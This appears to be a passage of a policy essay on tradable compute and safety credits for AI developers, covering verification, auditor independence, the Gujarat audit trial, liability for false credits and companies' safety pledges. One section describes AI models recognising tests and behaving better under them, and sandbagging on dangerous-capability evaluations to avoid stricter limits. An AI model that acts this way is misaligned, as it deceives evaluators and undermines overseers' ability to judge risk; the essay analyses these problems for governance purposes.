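Spending is the easiest of these to check. An auditor can read invoices and use meters and logs to measure how many chip-hours a developer used. But S could spend 20 units testing a model and learn nothing, or spend 2 and find and fix a serious flaw. If credits were based on spending, S would earn ten times as many for the wasted effort. S could also charge ordinary product work to its safety budget, since a chatbot that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

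A completed procedure, such as an outside test or a safety case, is slightly better evidence. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company now writes safety cases before large reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A registry could easily confirm that such a document existed before the run began. It would need people who understood the model as well as its developers did to judge whether the argument was sound.

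A company can also follow every procedure and remain unsafe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the oversight system encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts, so serious problems persisted while the industry complied with the formal rules. If credits had been awarded for completing procedures, these plants could have earned them despite the problems.

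The public mainly wants a reduction in risk, which is the hardest of the three to establish. The verifier has to estimate the risk both with and without the safeguard, and the accident in question may never have happened. The AI Futures Project uses a 1% monthly chance of causing a catastrophe to illustrate a possible legal limit for a company. Suppose a safeguard lowers a company's chance from 1% a month to 0.6%. If three such companies operated for three years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 34% without the safeguard and 52% with it. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguard worked.

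Some measures fall between a procedure and a reduction in risk. Anthropic set a goal of building a better method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to look for such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties on the company's biological weapons filters.

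This would be a better unit than hours of testing, because an outsider could check the result. But it measures the ability to find flaws, whereas the risk depends on how many remain after the company fixes those it found. Anthropic also wrote the goal and graded the result itself.

### When the risk multiplier is wrong

Under Christoph's risk multiplier, the amount of compute each permit allows would depend directly on a judgement about risk. He wants independent evaluations to inform the multiplier but gives no formula for it. Suppose developer S holds 100 permits and plans a 100-unit training run. With a multiplier of 1, it needs all 100. If the evaluators decide that its safeguards remove 40% of the risk, they set the multiplier at 0.6, so S needs only 60 permits and can sell the other 40. Developer B buys 30 and another developer buys 10. Both have a multiplier of 1, so together they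 use 40 more units of compute.

In the table below, one unit of risk is the risk from one unit of compute without special safeguards. Without the lower multiplier, S's 100 permits would allow 100 units of risk.

| What the safeguard really does | Risk from S's run | Risk from the buyers' extra compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 40% of the risk, as the evaluators thought | 60 | 40 | 100 |
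| Removes 20% | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Removes nothing | 100 | 40 | 140 |

If the safeguard does nothing, the scheme has added 40 units of compute for no gain in safety. Even if it works as claimed, the total risk is still 100, because the buyers use up the whole improvement. That may suit a regulator who thinks the cap is right and wants as much AI as it allows, but one who wants the risk to fall has to cancel some of the freed permits. If S could sell only 20 of the 40, the total risk would be 80 with a fully effective safeguard and 120 with a useless one.

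The regulator should release only as many permits as the evidence supports, so that trading doesn't raise the risk. If the evaluators are confident only that the safeguard removes at least 15% of the risk, S should be able to sell 15 permits.

Mistakes do more damage when the buyers also have low multipliers. At a multiplier of 0.6, the 40 permits cover about 67 units of compute. If none of the safeguards work, permits meant for 100 units have allowed about 167.

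These calculations assume that risk rises in proportion to compute, which may be wrong. If a dangerous ability appears only in runs above 120 units, the 30 permits that S sells to B make it possible.

Christoph compares his multiplier to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, and concludes that imperfect pricing still works better than no pricing. But loans default often enough for a bank regulator to learn which risks it has underestimated. An AI regulator can't wait for enough catastrophes to correct its multipliers, so it would have to rely on tests.

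### Models that behave differently under test

A factory chimney emits the same smoke whether or not anyone is measuring it. An AI model may behave differently if something about a task suggests that it is a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. The evaluators will then see it misbehave in only 1% of tests:

observed rate = true rate × share of tests the model doesn't recognise = 5% × 0.2 = 1%

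Running 100 times as many tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%. The evaluators could correct the estimate only if they knew how many of the tests the model had recognised.

Sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose, can undermine tests of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might make their models sandbag to avoid stricter limits, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this. Auditors could train the model further on the tested tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and use AI to search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. The extra training can show what a model can do, but is less useful for predicting how it will behave outside tests.

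Researchers are still investigating how serious this problem is. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will look for evidence that models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI acknowledges in *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

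Scores can be hard to interpret even when the model behaves normally. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because developers had released more powerful models by the time such studies finished. A regulator that waited for this kind of evidence would be issuing credits for an outdated model.

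Attaching money to the scores would probably make them less reliable. If a permit sells for $1 million, lowering S's multiplier from 0.7 to 0.6 on a 100-unit run is worth $10 million. S would have a strong reason to train its models on tasks that resemble the test, even if this did not improve their behaviour elsewhere.

### Publishing the safety research

The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, so auditors would not have to decide which research counts as safety. If S used its safety compute to make its models more capable, S would pay the full cost and its rivals would share the benefit. Suppose an experiment costs S $10 million and gives it a $30 million advantage if the result stays secret. Once B can read the result, S loses most of that advantage, so it has little reason to pass the experiment off as safety research.

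The group chose a starting share of 5% so that it would be acceptable even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. Companies would publish all results by default, and all code except in approved cases, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more in a particular case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company published any progress on capabilities. Regulators would adjust these rules until the rules produced useful safety research without too much capability research, and only then raise the share towards 25%. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety non-profits.

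The group concedes that too much openness could make the research less useful. A company might keep its newest algorithms and production code out of its safety experiments, because publishing them would help its competitors. Its researchers would then be studying systems unlike the ones it runs. Allowing more secrecy would make the research more relevant but would also make capability work easier to hide, and the group is unsure how much to allow. It considers an alternative in which the research stays private, while auditors check that it concerns safety and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights.

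Publication also doesn't stop safety research from improving capabilities. In its forecasts, the group assumes that the 25% of compute spent on safety would help capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly. Since the plan leaves only 5% for capability research, this would double the effective compute for it.

A company that published everything could still do worthless research. S might fill its quota by repeating an old experiment with small variations, and lose nothing by publishing the results. If S could sell credits for safety research above the minimum, it would have a reason to choose the cheapest work that qualified. Outsiders could see that the work was poor, but the registry would need a rule for rejecting it. An auditor would also have to check that each experiment used as much compute as S claimed.

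The credits would have to count units of compute, not percentage points. Suppose company S has 100 units of compute and spends 30% of them on published safety research, when the legal minimum is 25%. It sells the extra five percentage points to a company with 1,000 units, which then spends 20% instead of 25%. S has spent 5 more units on safety research than the law required, but the buyer has spent 50 fewer.

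### What happened to earlier promises

AI companies have made several public promises about safety that outsiders had no power to verify. One resembled a credit for spending. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would work on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

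OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received close to the promised 20%. Managers also routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

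OpenAI's promise was so vague that it is hard to say exactly how far the company fell short. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the Superalignment team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so the 20% may not all have been meant for the Superalignment team.

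The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. By Epoch AI's central estimates, 20% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2023 would have been 1.2% of what it had two years later. The comparison is rough because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Still, a company growing this fast could soon keep such a promise with a small share of its compute.

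In August 2024, Altman described the pledge as "at least 20%" of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company, which is much broader than research on controlling superhuman AI. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* quotes his post but summarises it as "up to 20%", changing a minimum to a maximum. A tradable credit would need to specify the total, the period and the eligible work before it was sold.

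Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. It said that in some cases it couldn't be sure whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company would find the strictest requirements very hard to meet alone. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

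The new policy sets nonbinding public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic also promises in the policy to report regularly on risk, with outside review in some circumstances. By the end of May, it had revised the policy three more times.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on and made future cooperation harder, though he commends it for saying so openly. In a credit market, B might have paid in 2025 for credits based on S's promise to pause in some future emergency, and those credits would have become worthless when S changed its policy. The registry can prevent this by issuing credits only for measures that the seller has already completed.

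Anthropic kept taking precautions after it dropped the pledge. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nobody paid Anthropic to do this, so a credit for either step would not have been additional.

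If a regulator used a company's own safety policy as the baseline, the company could earn more credits by weakening the policy. For example, a pause that the policy required would earn no credits, but the company could earn credits for the same pause by first removing the requirement. The baseline therefore has to come from a rule that the company can't change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compares companies more systematically, by scoring how well they kept promises made in 2023. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored at least 60%. But the commitments were often vague, and the government had created no system for monitoring them. The researchers had to rely on public information, so a company might have scored badly because it did little or published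 little. OpenAI's promise about compute was not one of these commitments, so its high score is not evidence that it kept that promise.

### Credits compared with minimum requirements

Instead of using safety credits, a regulator could require every developer to take certain measures. Christoph prefers trading because it minimizes the cost of compliance and avoids detailed rules that go out of date. Credits would also reward developers for doing more than the law requires and could compensate them for being cautious. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that it doesn't know whether other companies follow comparable standards.

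Trading works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne avoided in one place has the same effect on the climate as a tonne avoided anywhere else. But a safeguard on S's model doesn't make B's model safer. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of a serious accident, independently of the other, and each safeguard a developer installs halves its chance. If each installs the one safeguard the law requires, both have a 5% chance, and the chance of at least one accident is 9.75%. If S instead installs two and sells the credit for one to B, S has a 2.5% chance and B still has 10%. The chance of at least one accident is then 12.25%, even though the number of safeguards is the same.

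Fraud also does more damage when companies can trade. If S only pretends to install its one required safeguard, the chance of an accident rises to 14.5%. If S pretends to install two and sells B a credit for one of them, neither company has any protection, and the chance is 19%.

In a related argument for legal minimums, Amodei says that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how quickly AI can be used to improve itself and tie the pace of development to progress on safety.

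One of his proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait first. A waiting period looks fairly easy to check, because an auditor mainly needs to know when training ended and when researchers first used the model. But a company could leave the model untouched for 60 days and learn nothing about its dangers, so the rule has the same weakness as a credit for spending.

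Minimum requirements can also be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts think Amodei's proposals wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that people can't control. Once a company has met the minimum, it has no legal reason to do more.

Amodei thinks reputation can provide such a reason. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies often become more interested in the same practices. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Reputation also did not keep Anthropic's pause pledge in place under pressure from competitors. A legal minimum would at least bind those competitors too.

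A minimum safety requirement for models would depend on the same unreliable tests as a risk multiplier. But under a minimum requirement, a mistaken test result doesn't give another developer permission to use more compute or skip its own safeguards. Minimum requirements are therefore better for measures that protect a particular model.

The case for credits is stronger for published safety research, because B can use what S discovers. If S can do the research for half what it would cost B, trading could pay for more of it. A regulator could require basic safeguards from everyone, without trading, and allow credits only for published research above a separate minimum. Someone would still have to judge whether the research was worth a credit, and S would have an incentive to seek a lenient judge.

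## Choosing and paying the verifier

In most markets that rely on auditors, S could hire that lenient judge openly, because the company under audit picks and pays the auditor. This is how audits of accounts, food hygiene and carbon credits work. The auditor therefore has to weigh telling the truth against keeping a client.

Suppose credits sell for $1 million each and two firms offer to audit S's claim to 30 credits. The strict firm would approve only the 20 that the evidence supports, and the lenient one would approve all 30. S earns $10 million more by hiring the lenient firm. S can tell which firm is lenient by reading their past reports, so it doesn't have to bribe anyone or even say what it wants.

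B has no reason to prefer the strict firm unless the rules make it replace false credits. B needs 30 credits for its project, and with only 20 it would have to stop at 120 units instead of 130. Lenient audits also put more credits on sale, which lowers the price B pays.

The registry may not want a strict verifier either. If it charges $100,000 for each credit it issues, it earns $1 million more from 30 credits than from 20. The climate news outlet Drilled quotes research on carbon markets which found that sellers, buyers and registries "all gain when projects claim more credits". The losses fall on members of the public, who take no part in the sale.

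### The Gujarat trial

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when factories no longer choose their own auditors. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors every year. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

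The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid about $510 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about $850. Some reports sold for as little as $210, which suggests that the auditors had not taken all the required samples. Several of the most reputable auditors said they had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit.

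The regulator and the researchers tested a reform among 473 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | About $510 on average | About $960 in the first year; $740 to $1,120 in the second, depending on accuracy |
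| Oversight | Very little | A second team re-checked 20% of visits, usually within days |

The researchers also took independent readings at factories in the old system, so they could check the accuracy of both sets of audits. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors in the old system placed 73% of their readings just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it). Only 19% of the independent readings fell in that range, and most of the rest were above the limit. In the new system, auditors placed 39% of readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the independent readings. The gap therefore fell from 54 percentage points to 25, which is a large improvement, but a good deal of misreporting seems to have continued.

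The factories in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, they had lower concentrations of pollution than the others. Part of the reason may be that many factories already owned equipment for cleaning their waste and, by some accounts, hadn't been running it.

Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show which of them mattered most. Random assignment might have achieved little without the re-checks, or the higher fee might have produced much of the improvement by paying for real samples. The reforms also didn't make every factory submit an audit. In each year, 26% to 36% of the factories in each group submitted none, and the regulator left much of this unpunished. A compute registry could avoid that problem by issuing no credits until it has a report.

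A second experiment in the same study suggests that more inspections alone may not be enough. The regulator's inspectors visited some factories about four times a year instead of two. They cited these factories for more violations and threatened more of them with closure, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think there were too many steps between the visit and the penalty. A credit market could have fewer steps, because each unit an inspector finds would reduce the number of credits S can sell.

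### Whether better auditors could rescue carbon credits

*Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, a 2025 editorial in *Science* by Cynthia Giles and Cary Coglianese, argued that outside audits can't guarantee the quality of carbon credits. Giles ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, and Coglianese is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Carbon programmes have required audits for about 20 years, and auditors approved the projects that researchers later found to have received far too many credits.

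The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* explains that auditors who reject many credits are unlikely to get hired again. Even without that pressure, people tend to see the facts in a way that suits whoever they work for, usually without noticing. In laboratory experiments, auditors showed this bias when they were merely told to imagine representing the seller in an invented deal. Another experiment tried to correct the bias by making financial auditors explain their reasoning to a panel, but they sided with their clients even more.

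Audits of carbon projects leave a lot of room for bias, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles says she counted more than 100 judgments by auditors in a single audit.

Giles and Coglianese also looked at 95 forest, rice and cookstove projects already known to have claimed too many credits, to find out whether a few bad auditors were responsible. They report that 21 of the 33 auditors then approved by Verra had worked on at least one of these projects, in replies to their critics reprinted by REDD-Monitor in *Caveat emptor*. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites the result in a discussion of "extensive audit failure".

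Verra disputes this reading. Its *Beyond the Headlines* claims that just four auditors carried out most of the project validations where problems came to light, and that Verra suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects. Both counts could be accurate, but neither measures how good the auditors are. A firm that audits hundreds of projects is likely to have approved a bad one, and a firm with a large share of the market will have a large share of the failures. Comparing auditors would require knowing how many projects each approved and how many of those were sound. The case against letting sellers choose their auditors therefore rests more on incentives, and on trials such as Gujarat's, than on these 95 projects.

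Verra's main defence is that the party seeking a certificate pays for the audit in almost every industry. It asks who else would pay, and argues that supervision matters more. Its own staff review every audit, and since 2024 it has scored auditors on their accuracy and consistency. In the Gujarat trial, a central fund paid the auditors, and their reports improved. The trial also supports Verra's point about supervision, because the reform included re-checks. But Verra's fees rise with the number of credits it issues, so it has a financial reason to supervise leniently.

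Verra also says nobody can standardise the cost of an audit in advance, because projects differ so much. The Gujarat experiment could use one fee because 91% of its factories were in textiles. A fund for carbon projects would need several rates or have to pay by the hour. Data centres are probably similar enough for a fee based on the number of sites and chips.

The reforms address the financial part of Giles and Coglianese's argument. They may also reduce unconscious bias, since an auditor who works for a public fund has a different client to please, though the trial didn't measure this separately. They don't help with judgments about what would have happened without the credits. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney a few days later to check whether the first had reported truthfully, but a second auditor of a protected forest can only offer another opinion on how many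 trees the owner would have felled. A bonus for accuracy wouldn't help with the forest either, because the fund has no true figure to compare with the report and could only reward auditors for agreeing with each other.

The same limit applies to S. A second team can check how much S used, but not how much it would otherwise have used, so an honest auditor who follows a generous baseline rule will still approve empty credits. The auditors' trade association says in its own defence that auditors check whether a project followed the rules, and that the quality of the credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator". Gujarat's reforms are therefore much more useful for a market with a fixed cap than for one with baselines.

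### Larger stakes and fewer companies

Gujarat's most accurate auditors earned about $370 more per factory than its least accurate ones. A bonus of that size is too small to outweigh a bribe from S, which would make $10 million from 10 false credits. If S secretly offered its auditor half of that money, and a second team re-checked 20% of audits and always found the truth, the auditor would refuse only if getting caught cost more than $25 million ($5 million divided by 0.2). Few audit firms could pay such a fine, though losing their licence might cost the largest ones as much.

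A regulator could instead re-check every developer, which would bring the necessary penalty down to $5 million. That would be impractical for thousands of factories, but there are only about five leading AI developers, according to Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The second team would not have to repeat the whole audit. If S had ten sites, the team might visit two at random each year. A site with hidden work would have a 20% chance of a visit in any one year and a 67% chance over five years.

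Timing the second visit is harder than in Gujarat, because a factory that pollutes on Monday will usually still be polluting the next week, but S could turn its chips back on between visits. The second team would need sealed meters covering the days in between, or would have to arrive while the first team was still there.

Having so few auditors also weakens random assignment. If only three firms are qualified to audit S, each knows it will probably audit S again within a few years. S can't choose among them, but it can offer their staff jobs or hire the firms for other work, so the rules would have to restrict both.

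If the fund's income came from a charge on each credit, the auditors' budget would depend on how many credits they approved. A charge on the amount of compute each developer owns would avoid this, because S would pay the same whether the auditor approved 30 credits or none.

### Who could audit AI developers

The AI Futures Project lists government agencies, independent firms and representatives of other companies as possible auditors. It also distinguishes four levels of access: reading only public documents, putting questions to the company, using its internal systems as an employee would, and working inside it. An auditor embedded in the company could be a civil servant or a private specialist.

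| Auditor | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Can demand records if a law allows it | Need no fees from developers, but politicians may lean on them | Few AI specialists so far |
| Licensed private bodies | Depends on the licence and the contract | Weak if developers choose the body | Can recruit specialists, but few such bodies exist |
| Embedded auditors | The best, since they see systems and staff every day | At risk from long contact with one company | Need staff at every developer |
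| Rival developers | Poor, because S will guard its secrets | Poor, because they gain or lose from the result | The strongest technical knowledge |

Khan thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, given how few developers there are. The US government already has secure computers, classified intelligence and experts on biological and nuclear weapons. But it lacks access to the models, up-to-date testing methods and the developers' talent. Counting S's chips would require less of this expertise than judging a safety measure, so government inspectors look better suited to compute credits than to safety credits.

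The AI Futures Project worries that a hostile government could use safety judgments to punish a company it dislikes, and that nobody could prove the assessor was biased. Counting compute gives officials less discretion to do this, and makes it easier to expose them if they take bribes to ignore forbidden work.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, sets out the most detailed private alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, victims could not sue the developer for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball expects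 competition between the bodies to keep costs down and encourage new methods, such as monitoring by AI.

Ball recognizes that developers might choose the most lenient body, so he proposes a collective penalty. If a body negligently ignores one client's violations, the commission can revoke its licence, which removes legal protection from every developer the body has certified. S would then have a reason to avoid a body that is lenient with B.

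This threat would probably work less well for credits than for accidents. A model that causes serious harm attracts an investigation, but 30 false credits cause no visible damage, so the commission may never learn that a body was negligent. The commission may also hesitate to use revocation, which Ball himself calls a blunt instrument. With five developers and two or three bodies, revoking one licence could remove protection from half the industry, including companies that did nothing wrong.

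Ball's plan conflicts more deeply with the Gujarat trial. Ball wants developers to choose their verification body so that the bodies compete, but in Gujarat, letting factories choose their auditors appears to be a large part of what corrupted the audits. A regulator could keep some of the competition by having bodies compete for licences on cost and method, then assigning them to developers at random. Random assignment would stop developers from picking a lenient body, but also from picking a cheaper or more specialised one.

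Ball also expects the bodies to recruit from the AI industry, so some of their staff may own shares in the companies they judge. He suggests requiring staff to sell these shares, barring recent industry employees from the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. Each rule would make qualified people harder to find.

Embedding auditors inside companies solves the problem of access. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has had employee-level access to systems at Anthropic. An auditor embedded in S could notice an unexplained training run or a contract for rented chips that never appeared in the logs. But an auditor who works alongside S's engineers for years may come to see things as they do, so the fund should move embedded auditors between companies. Embedded auditors would also learn trade secrets. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI could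 do some of the auditing, since the operator can shut down a copy and erase its memory afterwards.

Rivals have the knowledge to spot a false claim, but each has a stake in the outcome. B is buying S's credits and wants them approved. A competitor selling its own credits wants the auditor to reject S's, because that raises the price. Ball adds that developers who share safety information directly may break competition law, and he thinks they must share it through a third party. Rivals could sensibly file challenges, with their evidence, for someone else to decide.

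Employees could do the same from inside. The AI Futures Project thinks interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to check how a company divides its compute, if the penalties for lying were harsh.

A regulator could also use several auditors. The AI Futures Project proposes this for estimates of risk, which it would average, giving each assessor the same weight at every company. For credits, the median would be safer. If three auditors put S's secure credits at 20, 20 and 30, the average is 23 but the median is 20, so the one lenient auditor doesn't raise the result.

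For compute credits, the evidence favours having a regulator assign the auditors, a common fund pay them, and government inspectors re-check their work, though nobody has tried this with AI developers.

### What current laws and pledges require

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, resembles Ball's plan. The attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer sued over an injury could use the certificate as a defence. AB 1405, from the same year, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would make bad auditors easier to trace, but both bills, as introduced, let developers choose who audited them.

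In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law that takes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its starting point. Large developers would hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with the safety requirements, including the framework each developer writes for itself. Companies under audit also hired their own auditors in Gujarat, where this arrangement failed.

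Khan points out that such an audit would check whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or what the developer had redacted from it. She also finds that the existing state laws and voluntary codes don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. So an auditor's approval under one could mean something different from approval under another.

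OpenAI's plan would also have a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A credit registry would instead need to delay the sale until verification is complete.

The White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory could pick a lenient auditor without breaking the law.

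Earlier that month, Amodei had committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors in November. These pledges could give outsiders much better access than a yearly audit does. But the developer still decides whom to let in, and it can withdraw a voluntary promise when competition makes the promise hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment.

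None of these bills, plans or pledges creates a market in compute or safety credits. They concern whether a developer follows safety rules, not how much compute it uses. An auditor could confirm that S had fully followed its safety framework without counting its chips.

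## Deciding who pays when a credit is false

Even a good auditor will sometimes approve a false credit, and somebody has to bear the cost. Under seller liability, S pays a penalty and B may still use the credit. Under buyer liability, the credit is cancelled, or invalidated, possibly long after B has used it, and B has to replace it. The choice affects how honestly S reports, how carefully B chooses sellers and how much trade takes place.

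### When a false credit pays

Suppose a credit sells for a price p of 10, counting money in units of $100,000. S sells credits without cutting its use, and the regulator has a chance q of finding out. If it does, S loses f for each false credit, including any refund of the price. Cheating is profitable when

p > q × f

If q is 1/4, f has to be at least 40 to deter S. A law can set the penalty at 40, but if S goes bankrupt after paying 20 for each false credit, the real penalty is 20 and cheating costs S only 5 on average. The regulator would then have to find half of all false credits, instead of a quarter, to deter S.

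Because of bankruptcy, S also pays less per false credit in a large fraud than in a small one. If S has 600, it can pay the full 40 on each of 10 false credits, but only 20 on each of 30. So S might fake 30 credits even though it would not fake 10, unless the larger fraud were much easier to detect.

The necessary penalty rises with the price of credits. If the price rises to 20, the penalty f has to be 80, so a regulator should set the penalty as a multiple of the market price rather than as a fixed sum. False credits lower the price by adding to the supply. Cason (2010) notes in *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?* that this makes it cheaper for everyone else to comply. If the price fell to 6, a penalty of 24 would be enough, but the false credits would already have let total use exceed the cap.

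The economists Stranlund and Dhanda showed, as Cason explains, that targeting audits at the developers that value computing most, and so would find it hardest to cut back, doesn't work in a permit market. Each developer keeps computing until one more unit is worth no more to it than the price of a credit, p. Hiding a unit therefore gains every developer p, because a seller has one more credit to sell and a buyer has one fewer to buy, so B needs auditing as much as S does. In a laboratory test by Murphy and Stranlund, violations were unrelated to participants' costs when they could trade, although those who needed to buy permits still broke the rules more often. The regulator may still have good reason to check some developers more than others, for example those with few assets to seize or many places to hide chips.

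A regulator can also use a developer's record to decide how strictly to treat it. In a model that Winston Harrington published in 1988, the regulator moves anyone it catches into a strict group, with more frequent inspections or higher fines, and lets them out after good behaviour. Suppose S can pay only 20. In the ordinary group, where q is 1/4, a false credit earns S 5 a year on average. In the strict group, where q is 0.4, it still earns 2. But suppose a year of honesty in the strict group gives S an even chance of returning to the ordinary one. If S values next year's money at 90% of this year's, being honest in the strict group is worth about 29 in the long run, while cheating there for ever is worth 20.

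Cason's *An Experimental Study of Transactions Costs, Liability Rules and Point-Nonpoint Source Trading* describes a laboratory test of this model. Participants cheated more when honesty cost more and when they were less likely to switch groups, as Harrington predicted, though their behaviour changed more gradually than in the model. The weakness for credits is that S stays honest only until it returns to the ordinary group. With about five leading developers to watch, a regulator would do better to raise q to 1/2 for all of them, which would deter S all the time.

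In Cason's experiments, participants also made more false reports when they could save unused permits, because a permit left over this year can be sold the next. Saving might increase the temptation more in a compute market. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year and the price of a unit triples as a result, S can wait and sell a false credit for 30, so the penalty has to be 120 instead of 40.

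### Making the buyer replace it

Buyer liability gives B a reason to care whether S is honest. Suppose a share h of the credits on sale are false and B can't tell which. Each time the regulator exposes one of B's credits, B has to buy a replacement at price r. On average, B loses

h × q × r

on each credit. Let h be 0.4 and r be 12, which is more than the usual 10 because B has to buy at the last minute. When q is 1/4, B's expected loss is 1.20 per credit. When q is 0.9, it is 4.32. If a credit that is certain to be valid costs 10, B will pay up to 8.80 for an ordinary one when detection is weak and 5.68 when it is strong.

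The regulator therefore still has to find false credits under buyer liability. Suppose B knows that all of S's credits are false. If q is 1/4, each has an expected replacement cost of only 3, so B gains by buying them at any price below 7. If q is 0.9, the expected cost is 10.80, and B would be better off paying 10 for a valid credit than taking a false one for free.

### When buyers inspect, discount or avoid a seller

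An honest seller loses money when buyers discount its credits because they can't distinguish it from a dishonest seller. On 30 credits, the discount costs S 36 when q is 1/4 and about 130 when q is 0.9. If an independent inspection costing 50 would remove the discount, S would pay for it only when detection was strong. B could order the inspection instead and bargain for a lower price, but their maximum combined saving would be the same.

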